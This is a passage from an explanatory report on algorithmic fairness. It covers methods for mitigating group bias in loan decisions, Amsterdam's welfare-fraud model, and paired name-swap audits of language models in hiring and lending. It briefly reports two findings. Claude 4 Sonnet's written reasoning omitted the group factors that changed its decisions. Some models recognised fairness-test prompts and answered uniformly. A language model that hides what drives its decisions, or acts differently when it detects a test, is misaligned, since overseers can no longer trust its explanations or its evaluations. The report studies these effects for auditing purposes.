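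Hsiao and colleagues plan to take the settings where no measure can improve without another getting worse, and study which of them people consider fair. They also ask whether the design of the tool changes people's idea of fairness. The Mack Institute at Wharton lists the project as a funded research proposal, and its abstract reports no findings. If the design does change people's answers, those answers won't reveal a preference people already had, even if the tool shows every consequence.

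*Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test of whether people's stated fairness preferences hold when the outcome is real. Crowd workers would vote on how to pay out bonuses, and the vote would determine actual pay for half of them and be hypothetical for the other half. Comparing the two groups' votes would show how far stated preferences can be trusted, at least when the voters' own money is involved.

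### From answers to a decision

A lender still has to turn many people's answers into one rule. *EARN Fairness* offers a procedure whose name stands for its four steps: explain, ask, review and negotiate. For the lender, it could work like this:

1. *Explain.* The lender invites borrowers, refused applicants and loan officers, and shows them what each criterion compares, using its own figures.
2. *Ask.* Each person separately chooses the criteria they care about and the largest gap they would accept.
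3. *Review.* The group looks at everyone's choices together, along with how the current tool performs on each.
4. *Negotiate.* The group tries to agree on a criterion and a tolerance, and gives its reasons.

Asking people separately before they meet records their views before anyone else can change them. In the *EARN Fairness* study, 18 participants answered separately, and no two chose the same set of tolerances. On average, they accepted a gap of about 9 percentage points between broad groups and 13 points between smaller subgroups. The lender's 15-point gap in false positive rates exceeds both averages, but the tolerances varied enough that some participants might have accepted it.

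Many of the 18 also preferred criteria that the large surveys don't offer. Six chose counterfactual fairness, and five chose consistency, a form of individual fairness. People who can build their own test don't necessarily limit it to race and sex. In *I think this is fair* (2025), where 26 participants matched criteria to particular features, one applied counterfactual fairness to a person's job, property and whether they had a telephone.

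The lender should check which combinations of criteria are possible before the group meets, or the group may agree on two that can't both hold. It may also help to negotiate about consequences instead of formulas. *Learning to be fair* describes a programme that pays for rides to court. If one group lives farther away, spending the same amount on each group means fewer rides overall, and possibly more people penalised for missing a hearing. The researchers therefore ask stakeholders how they would balance equal spending against court appearances, then compute the policy that best fits the answers.

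In a negotiation, loan officers may dominate the discussion because they know the subject, and a refused applicant who needs credit may not want to argue with the bank. A lender that uses this procedure should publish the separate answers from the second step next to the final agreement, so that outsiders can see, for example, whether nearly all the refused applicants from group A wanted a smaller gap in false positive rates than the agreement allows.

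## Building a criterion into a model and testing the result

Suppose the lender's negotiation ends with an agreement that each error rate can differ by at most five percentage points between groups A and B. The false negative rates already match, but the false positive rates are 15 points apart. The lender can try to close that gap by changing the training data, changing how it trains the model, or leaving the model as it is and changing how it uses the predictions.

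### Reweighting the data

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a way to remove the link between group and outcome from the training data without altering anyone's record. The method gives each person a weight, so they count for more or less than one person. Holistic AI, which offers the method in a software library, defines the weight as the expected probability of a person's combination of group and outcome, divided by the observed probability. The expected probability is what it would be if group and outcome were unrelated.

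Say the lender trains its model on 2,000 past borrowers with the same default rates as groups A and B. Half belong to group A, and 35% of all the borrowers defaulted. If default were unrelated to group, 17.5% of the borrowers, or 350 people, would be defaulters from group A. There are actually 500, so each of them gets a weight of 350/500, or 0.7.

| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
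| Group A, defaulted | 500 | 350 | 0.70 |
| Group A, repaid | 500 | 650 | 1.30 |
| Group B, defaulted | 200 | 350 | 1.75 |
| Group B, repaid | 800 | 650 | 0.81 |

In the weighted data, 35% of each group defaults. This pushes the model towards demographic parity, but it may also affect error rates, which the lender would have to check. The method makes most sense when the records are biased. One of Kamiran and Calders's examples is an employment bureau whose records show companies favouring white men for board-level jobs. But if group A really does default more often, a model trained on the weighted data will tend to understate the risk in A and overstate it in B.

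### Adding a constraint to the training

Training normally minimises the number of mistakes. A lender can add a penalty that grows with the gap between groups, but then it has to decide how large the penalty should be. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, let an algorithm work this out. They call their method a reduction because it turns the problem into a series of ordinary training problems in which some mistakes cost more than others. For the lender's false positive rates, it works like this:

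1. Train a model in the usual way, with every mistake costing 1.
2. Compare each group's false positive rate with the overall rate. The rates are 20% in A, 5% in B and 10.8% overall.
3. Raise the cost of wrongly flagging someone in A and lower it in B. The first adjustment might set the costs at 1.40 and 0.75.
4. Train again with the new costs.
5. Repeat until neither new costs nor a new model would improve the result by more than a small, preset amount.
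6. Keep all the models, and choose one at random for each applicant.

Step 3 raises the cost by 0.40 for each of 500 creditworthy people in A and lowers it by 0.25 for each of 800 in B, so the two changes balance at 200 each. Kearns and colleagues extend this scheme to many overlapping groups with a game between a Learner and an Auditor.

The method can enforce demographic parity or equalised odds, but not predictive parity or calibration. The last two compare people who get the same flag or score, and changing the model changes who those people are.

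Agarwal and colleagues tested the reductions method on four datasets, including the COMPAS data. Except on a Dutch census dataset, almost every approach they compared cut the gaps substantially with little loss of accuracy. Reweighting often left a substantial gap in the share flagged. Adjusting the decisions afterwards removed the gaps but sometimes caused more mistakes than necessary. The reductions method generally matched or beat the others.

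With this approach, the lender also doesn't need to know an applicant's group when making a decision, only when training the model. But a model that doesn't take group as an input can only narrow the gap through inputs that are related to group. It might be more lenient with everyone from a neighbourhood where most people belong to group A, including the few who belong to B.

The guarantee is weaker for small groups. For most types of model, the uncertainty about the gap on new applicants shrinks with the square root of the group's size in the training data, so it is about ten times as large for a group of 100 people as for one of 10,000.

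### Changing the decisions

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts the decisions based on its output. A lender can equalise one error rate by using a separate threshold for each group. Equalising both error rates is harder because lowering a threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives. The method therefore allows some randomness in the decisions.

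The lender can give group B the error rates of group A by following the model for a share w of B's applicants, refusing a share r at random and accepting a share a at random. The shares must satisfy

w + r + a = 1
0.05w + r = 0.20 (false positive rate)
0.20w + a = 0.20 (false negative rate)

Adding the last two lines gives 0.25w + r + a = 0.40. Since r + a = 1 − w, it follows that w is 0.80, r is 0.16 and a is 0.04. The expected results for B's 1,000 applicants are:

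| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Model followed, refused | 128 | 32 |
| Model followed, accepted | 32 | 608 |
| Refused at random | 32 | 128 |
| Accepted at random | 8 | 32 |

Wrongful refusals in group B rise by 120, with no benefit to group A.

Hardt and colleagues show why the lender can't do better with these predictions. Equal error rates have to be achievable in every group, so the group the model serves worst sets the limit. They see this as an advantage because it gives the decision-maker a reason to improve the model for that group. Suppose better data on group A, such as records of rent payments, would cut its false positive rate from 20% to 5%. With no fairness rule, the lender would gain 75 good customers. If it had to equalise error rates, it would gain 195, because it could also stop refusing 120 creditworthy people in group B.

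This is the best argument for the method, but it only works if such data exist and the lender can afford them. Until then, people in group B are worse off because the lender knows too little about group A. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) makes gathering information part of the method by letting the decision-maker find out more about some people than others, and reports that this outperforms randomisation.

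### Levelling down

The random refusals in group B are an example of *levelling down*, which means making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that levelling down results from measuring fairness only as a gap between groups. The gap can close because one group's results get better or because the other's get worse. In cancer screening, for example, a hospital could equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it serves well.

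A fairness constraint can make one group worse off without helping the other. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a platform that had to show important ads equally to men and women. When competition from other ads was strong, the constraint made men worse off and left women no better off. Requiring the platform to show the important ads as often as before prevented this. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found a similar problem with real ads. The system Meta built to comply with a discrimination settlement improved the official measure, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

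Mittelstadt and colleagues allow that equality could sometimes justify such losses, but they object that developers rarely measure what they would need to know to justify them. They propose *minimum rate constraints*, which set a standard that every group must meet instead of requiring the groups to match. For example, the lender could require a false positive rate of at most 10% in each group. Group B already meets this standard. The lender could meet it in group A with its current tool by ignoring half the flags at random.

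| | Creditworthy people refused (A, B) | Future defaulters accepted (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 100, 40 | 100, 40 |
| Random decisions in B | 100, 160 | 100, 40 |
| At most 10% false positives, current tool | 50, 40 | 300, 40 |
| Better data on A | 25, 40 | 100, 40 |

The minimum standard at least helps some applicants, since 50 more creditworthy people in group A get loans. But the lender also makes 200 more loans to people who will default, which may hurt them as well as the lender. Better data are the only option in the table that harms no applicant, so a lender should find out what they would cost before it randomizes any decisions.

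### Keeping the scores calibrated

If loan officers or investors use the scores directly, the lender may want to keep them calibrated within groups while equalising one error rate across groups. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) worked out a way to do this in *On Fairness and Calibration*, but they found the solution unsatisfactory.

They measure errors with average scores, as the balance conditions do. The lender's calibrated scores are 0.8 for anyone flagged and, for everyone else, 0.2 in A and 0.05 in B. Future defaulters therefore have an average score of 0.68 in A and 0.65 in B. The false negative measure is one minus that average, or 0.32 in A and 0.35 in B.

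To equalise these, the lender has to make A's scores less informative. It picks a share α of the group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, 0.5. If it did this to everyone in A, the false negative measure would be 0.5, so the share it needs is

α = (0.35 − 0.32) / (0.50 − 0.32) = 1/6

The scores stay calibrated, because half of a randomly chosen sixth of group A would default. But the average score of creditworthy applicants in group A rises from 0.32 to 0.35, while the average in group B is 0.09. This widens the gap that the applicant from group A complained about.

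The lender can't equalise the false positive measure, which is the average score of people who would repay. It would have to worsen B's scores until creditworthy people there averaged 0.32, but even giving everyone in B the base rate of 0.2 would raise that average only to 0.2. Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem with COMPAS. They prove that no other calibrated method makes fewer errors than theirs if the original scores are the best available. Even so, they doubt that people would accept a consequential decision based on information withheld at random, and they recommend better data for the group with more errors.

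#### Decisions that satisfy sufficiency

Even calibrated scores can lead to decisions that fail sufficiency, as in the lender's case. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives a method for deriving the most accurate decisions that satisfy sufficiency. For each group, the method finds the pairs of default rates, one for refused people and one for accepted people, that the scores make possible. It then searches the pairs possible in every group for the one that gives the most accurate decisions.

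With the lender's current scores, a useful tool cannot give accepted applicants in groups A and B the same default rate. Nobody in group A has a risk below 20%, so accepted applicants in that group must default at a rate of at least 20%. Group B's overall default rate is 20%, so a useful tool must achieve a lower rate among the people it accepts from B.

Suppose better data let the lender give half of group A a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Benger and Ligett's method would now find a rule under which 80% of refused applicants and 10% of accepted applicants default in both groups:

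- In A, refuse all 500 people with a score of 0.9 and about 71 of the 500 with a score of 0.1, chosen at random.
- In B, refuse about 143 of the 200 people with a score of 0.8, chosen at random, and accept everyone else.

The lender would make about 271 mistakes instead of 180. It would turn away 71 people with a 10% risk while lending to 57 with an 80% risk, which would be hard to justify to the 71 people turned away.

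The loss of accuracy can be much smaller when scores take many values. Benger and Ligett started with a rule for American credit scores under which 91% of accepted white applicants and 79% of accepted black applicants repaid. Their method raised the rate for accepted black applicants to 91%, and accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 86.8%. They point out that exact sufficiency gets harder to achieve with more groups, because the same pair of rates must be possible in every group.

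### Legal limits

Some of these methods may be illegal for lenders because they treat applicants differently by group. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate by race, sex or several other traits in any part of a credit transaction. Separate thresholds by race, or random refusals for one race only, would be very hard to reconcile with the Act. Reweighting and the reductions method are easier to defend because they need group membership only during training. In hiring, Congress's 1991 ban on race-norming also rules out separate cut-offs by race.

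The four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb for judging hiring by its results, and an employer that falls short of it can still defend its procedure as necessary for the job. Federal support for this approach has weakened. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral practices with unequal results, and that November the consumer finance regulator proposed to stop recognising such claims in lending. An order can't repeal a statute, though, so American employers could still face private lawsuits.

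European Union law also restricts the use of group membership, even when it improves predictions. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 court ruling that stopped insurers from charging women less than men, despite men's higher accident rates. Courts ask whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, and EU law has no four-fifths rule. The AI Act of 2024 treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. It lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

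### Testing the result

The lender should choose which groups to compare before it looks at the results, or it may be tempted to report only the comparisons that turn out well. It should also include groups that the fix wasn't meant to help, since narrowing one gap can widen another.

The next step is to estimate each gap on applicants who weren't in the training data, together with a confidence interval. If fₐ and f_b are the false positive rates in the two groups, and nₐ and n_b are the numbers of people who would repay, the standard error of the gap is

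√( fₐ(1 − fₐ)/nₐ + f_b(1 − f_b)/n_b )

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Suppose the test sample contains 1,000 people from group B but only 50 from group A. In A, 25 would repay and the tool wrongly refuses 5 of them. In B, it wrongly refuses 40 of 800. The gap is 15 points, as before, but the standard error is

√( 0.2 × 0.8/25 + 0.05 × 0.95/800 ) = 0.080

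so the interval runs from about −1 to 31 points. The data are compatible with no gap or with a gap twice as large as the estimate. With 1,000 people in each group, it would run from 11 to 19 points, and the tool would clearly fail a five-point tolerance.

A lender with the small sample could truthfully report no statistically significant gap, but this would be very misleading. A better rule is that a tool passes only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, fails if the whole interval lies outside it, and otherwise needs more data. The lender would need about 270 creditworthy people from group A to narrow the interval to five points either side. The formula is only approximate for a sample as small as 25.

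Testing has to continue after the lender starts using the tool, because both the applicants and the people who act on the predictions change. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Explanations of the model's predictions helped participants notice the bias when gender was an input, but not when the model used attendance at a women's college instead. In both cases, the explanations made participants more likely to accept the biased predictions. A lender that shows explanations to its loan officers should therefore test the officers' final decisions as well as the model's output.

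Finally, the lender should look for harm that the chosen criterion can't detect. In an experiment with deliberately disturbed inputs, *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) tightened the limit on the gap in positive predictions between men and women. At first, one model correctly identified positive cases 17 percentage points more often among men than among women. At the strictest limit, the rate was 3 points higher among women. With another type of model, a 9-point lead for men became a 9-point lead for women. Listing how many people in each group gained or lost from the change would reveal such reversals, as well as levelling down.

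### Amsterdam's welfare model

Few institutions have followed these steps as thoroughly as the city of Amsterdam. It built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and gave journalists the code and detailed results. Investigators can demand an applicant's bank statements or visit their home unannounced, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of cases.

The model computed a score from 15 pieces of information, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. It didn't use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

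| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the third measure, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, while the false positive rate divides it by only those with nothing to investigate. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged by the city's measure, and 1.7 times as likely by the false positive rate. The second comparison seems closer to what an innocent applicant would complain about. By the remaining measure, the share of flags that were wrong, the model was less fair to Dutch applicants.

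Applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst on the city's measure, with a figure almost twice that of Western applicants. The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one, and it did the reverse for the other applications. When it tested the new model on past applications, the gap had almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of wrong flags had grown, and so had the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked.

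In mid-2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 new welfare applications through the model. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women more often than men, the opposite of the original pattern. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that needed checking. The city ended the project that November after spending roughly €500,000.

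Lighthouse Reports has a better explanation for the extra flags than for the reversal in bias. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. When fewer applications deserve investigation, a smaller share of flags is right, even if error rates stay the same. If the false positive and false negative rates are both 20%, four out of five flags are right when half the applications deserve investigation, but fewer than one in four when 7% do. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but wouldn't have explained why the bias changed direction.

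Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged in the pilot, but chance may explain part of that gap. In an invented example with a gap of the same size, a model wrongly flags 11% of 800 women and 9% of 800 men. The 95% interval for the difference would run from −1 to 5 percentage points, which includes zero. This suggests that a pilot of 1,600 people could easily be too small to tell a new bias from noise.

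The city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates, and dropped age and several other inputs in response to members' comments. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, saying that it affected people's fundamental rights and that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. One advocate for recipients feared that officials would hide behind the technology, making mistakes harder to correct. The city went ahead anyway. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, it promised that several employees would examine a flagged case before anyone made a decision. Neither this review nor equalising the share of people wrongly investigated answers the council's objection to profiling applicants in the first place.

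A right of appeal might not have persuaded recipients. In a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, such a right only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in welfare decisions made with AI, and people who didn't receive benefits overestimated recipients' trust.

Ending the project also didn't give applicants a fair process. The city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, without holding them to the test the model had to pass. Pulitzer Center reports that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically, and that the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it.

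## Applying fairness criteria to language models

Amsterdam's model turned 15 pieces of information into one score, and the city could check the score against past investigations. Developers train a language model, by contrast, on huge amounts of text so that it can write a reply to almost any request. The lender could give one a complete loan application, including letters and bank statements, and ask for a yes or no. A borrower could use the same model to write the letters. Most of the criteria so far require a decision, a recorded outcome and a known set of people, all of which are missing when a model helps someone write a letter.

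### Which criteria survive

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that the standard fairness criteria can't make a general-purpose language model fair. How far each criterion still applies depends on whether an institution uses the model for one kind of decision or people use it for anything they like.

| Criterion | One kind of decision, such as loans | Any use |
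|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the protected trait | The lender can delete names, but other details may reveal the group | The training text is full of references to groups |
| Demographic parity | The lender can compare refusal rates | Often nobody is accepting or refusing anything |
| Equalised odds and calibration | The lender needs repayment records, and for calibration a score as well | A letter or summary usually has no outcome to check |
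| Individual fairness | Someone must define which applicants are alike | Someone must do so for every use |
| Counterfactual fairness | The lender needs a causal model of lending | Every use needs its own causal model |

Deleting names is a weak remedy even for a single task. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that applicants' ethnic and cultural background could still be recovered from résumés without names, although this doesn't prove that the remaining clues affect decisions.

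Anthis and colleagues' main argument about group criteria is that whether a model satisfies them depends on the population. Suppose a model approves loans for everyone with a steady job and no one else. In a region where 30% of each group lacks a steady job, it satisfies demographic parity. In a region where 40% of group A and 20% of group B lack one, the same model violates it. A lender knows where it lends, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list all the places and tasks in which people will use it.

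The tasks also have conflicting requirements. A loan decision should normally ignore an applicant's sex, but medical advice may depend on the patient's sex, so removing that information from the model altogether would make the advice worse.

Combining models that are each fair doesn't guarantee a fair system. Suppose one model screens applications, another checks the documents, and each on its own would pass half of each group. If both pass the same half of group A, 50% of that group gets through. If only half of the group B applicants who pass one model also pass the other, 25% of group B gets through.

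Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved their conclusion mathematically. Their conclusion concerns the model as a general product, so a lender that fixes the task and the population and tracks the outcomes of its loans can still test its own decisions for fairness. They recommend evaluations of this kind and want developers to share data on how people use their models. Researchers in testing had a similar disagreement over whether fairness is a property of a test or of how the test is used. For language models, it seems clearly better to treat fairness as a property of use.

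### The paired test

Most researchers who test language models for fairness have no outcomes to work with, so they use a method that doesn't need any. Economists developed it by sending employers fictitious applications that were identical except for the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to 14 language models:

1. Write an application and make two copies, one with a name common among black Americans and one with a name common among white Americans.
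2. Give the model each copy separately, with the same job advert and the same instructions, and record whether it would invite the applicant to a phone interview.
3. Count the pairs in which the answers differ. Call the number in which only the white-named applicant gets an interview b, and the number in which only the black-named applicant does c.
4. Divide b − c by the number of pairs. This is the gap in interview rates.
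5. Check whether chance could explain the gap by calculating (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c). A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favoured the white applicant in 953 of them (b) and the other applicant in 443 (c). The gap in favour of white applicants is 510/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, and the test statistic is about 186. If a model gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the tester averages the score differences within pairs.

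Only pairs with different answers say anything about the gap, so the number of pairs needed depends on how common they are. If a share d of pairs differ, a standard approximation, which appears in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), gives the smallest gap that a test of n pairs will detect 80% of the time as 2.8 × √(d/n). Solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × d / gap²

| Gap to detect | Pairs needed if 10% differ | Pairs needed if 20% differ |
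|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 7,900 | 15,700 |

*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests, calculates that about 30 differing pairs are enough if three quarters of them favour the same group. This agrees with the table, since 10% of 310 pairs is 31, and a three-to-one split among those gives a gap of 5 points. Testers who examine many traits at once need more pairs because they must guard against false alarms. With a strict correction and 20% of pairs differing, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) could not detect gaps smaller than about 4 to 5 points using 1,000 to 2,000 pairs.

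*Instability Floors* (2026), which concerns medical uses, explains that counting how often a model's answer changes does not measure bias, because the count ignores which group each change favours. In Gao and colleagues' data, GPT-oss-120b changed its answer in 12% of pairs, but 1,382 changes favoured the white applicant and 1,421 the black one. Gemma-4-31B changed its answer in only 2% of pairs, but nearly two thirds of those changes favoured the black applicant, so of the two models, only Gemma has a significant gap.

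Changes that cancel out can still be harmful, since a model could favour one group for office jobs and the other for warehouse jobs. In a related result, *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that the model put very little direct weight on gender or ethnicity, but the way it scored candidates still varied with both. A tester can check for plain instability by also swapping one white-associated name for another.

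A paired test's bigger limitation is that it covers only part of what people mean by fairness. It is narrower than counterfactual fairness because it changes only the name in the file. The lender's original tool could give each application the same answer whatever name is on it and still have unequal false positive rates across groups.

### Results for hiring and lending

In Gao and colleagues' tests, only the 2023 model favoured white and male applicants. Later ones favoured black and female applicants slightly or showed no clear gap. These are six of the 14, with positive numbers favouring white or male applicants:

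| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suspect that changes in how developers train models to behave well caused it. However, their evidence for the earlier pattern comes from a single model, and they didn't test the explanation.

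Gaps can be much larger when the prompt looks more like real hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with the simple setting of earlier studies, where instructions not to discriminate kept gaps close to zero. They then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, while keeping the instructions. When the prompt described Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured black applicants by 6 to 9 points. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps always favoured black and female applicants, and deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

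Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Claude 4 Sonnet reached opposite decisions on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent group, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A lender that reviews a model's explanations one at a time could therefore miss a gap that a paired test would easily find.

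Newer models do better in a plain setting. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In lending, applications with black-associated names scored 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to matter much even if it is real.

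This result doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, without company descriptions or quotas, and only 12 basic applications in each field. A lender most needs to know whether the 2026 models would also pass with realistic context, and it can find out by running the test with its own prompt and files.

The design of a test can affect the results as much as the applicants' names. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applicants, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as the largest effect of any group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) deals with this by running every comparison in both orders. When asked the purpose of a request to rank four identical files, models usually described it as a fairness test, and they gave all four the same rank. They never described single applications this way, which is a good reason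 to submit the copies separately.

In one extra experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran found that the way they assigned names had accidentally given black applicants weaker files on average. This looked like a bias of about 0.3 points until they balanced the files.

#### Salaries and stated reasons

A model can favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five older models 2,484 résumés in versions for men and women of six ethnic groups. Every model estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an ordinary recruiter, estimated white men's pay at an average of $899 more than white women's, although it was more likely to give women an interview in Gao and colleagues' test.

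But the versions also differed in wording, describing a man as "decisive" where a woman was "empathetic". Keita and colleagues tested the same wording for both. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the differing descriptions explained the rest.

Lenders also have to give reasons when they refuse an application. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) builds pairs from real American mortgage applications, changes the neighbourhood instead of the name, and compares the reasons for refusal as well as the decisions. Comparing the reasons is useful because an applicant who gets the wrong one may spend a year fixing something that wasn't the problem.

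### Prompts and internal edits

Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions against bias, from a one-line legal reminder to several paragraphs on equal opportunity, and none was reliable once the prompt included realistic details. Their alternative is to edit the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading:

1. Run the model on texts that differ in the race or gender of the person described, and average the activations for each group.
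2. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that tracks the trait.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction.
4. Whenever the model reads an application, move its activations to that midpoint and leave everything else alone.

If texts about white people average 3 along the direction and texts about black people average 1, the edit sets every application to 2. The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of an alumni group from a historically black university. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

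The edit also changed the models' overall acceptance rates. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 54% to 67%, while Mistral's fell from 40% to 33%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit probably did more than correct bias, because closing a 12-point gap entirely by accepting more of the less favoured group would raise the average by only 6 points. A lender using the edit would have to check whether the extra people it accepts repay their loans. It would also need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell their models as an online service don't normally give.

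### When identical treatment is the mistake

Paired tests assume that changing the group should never change the answer, which is reasonable for loan decisions but not for every question people ask a language model. The American military draft has applied to men and not to women, so a model that gives both the same answer about whether they could be drafted is wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring such differences.

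They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions of their own. In half, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. They use two measures:

- *Difference awareness* is the share of the first half in which the model picks the correct group.
- *Contextual awareness* is the number of those correct picks, divided by itself plus the number of times the model singles out a group when it shouldn't.

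Suppose there are 1,000 questions of each kind. A model picks the correct group 600 times and wrongly singles one out 200 times. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 75%.

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B had almost perfect scores on two popular older benchmarks but rarely reached 75% on either difference awareness or contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias usually made its difference awareness worse, even on factual questions. For example, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to "neither" after being told to avoid bias.

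The problem persists in newer models. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether particular occupations should make an effort to recruit more black or white Americans. Where the benchmark calls for such an effort, the model chose the expected group 77% of the time. When then asked to make sure its answer was unbiased and free of stereotypes, it chose that group 5% of the time.

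Zhang and colleagues suspect that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule, so they had the models first decide whether group membership was relevant, then answer. GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness on the recruitment questions rose to 90%, but the model judged group membership relevant in 97% of cases, when it was relevant in only half. The results imply that its accuracy on questions that called for equal treatment fell from 44% to 14%. The method worked better on questions about which of two assumptions is more harmful, where overall accuracy rose from 57% to 69%.

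Calling some of these answers errors is also a problem. The draft question has a factual answer, but whether employers should make special efforts to recruit black managers is a moral question on which Americans disagree. A low score on such a question may only mean that the model's answers reflect different values from the benchmark's. Wang and colleagues therefore separate factual questions from value-based ones, and advise users to choose those whose values they accept.

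### Do models judge fairness as people do?

There is only poor evidence that a lender can learn which rule borrowers would find fair by asking a language model, although this would be faster and cheaper than a survey.

Language models can respond much as people do in the ultimatum game. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) put reasoning models in the responder's position and steered them towards sadness or disgust. Most then rejected more offers, as people in those moods do. But the game is so well studied that the models may have learned the pattern from descriptions of earlier experiments. A game that nobody has written about would be a better test.

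Language models also differ from people in how they punish unfairness. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared people with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in a task where they could pay to punish an unfair split. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more often overall and were less sensitive to the cost. Their rate of punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. This looks more like enforcing a rule of equal shares than Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion, in which a small gap matters only a little.

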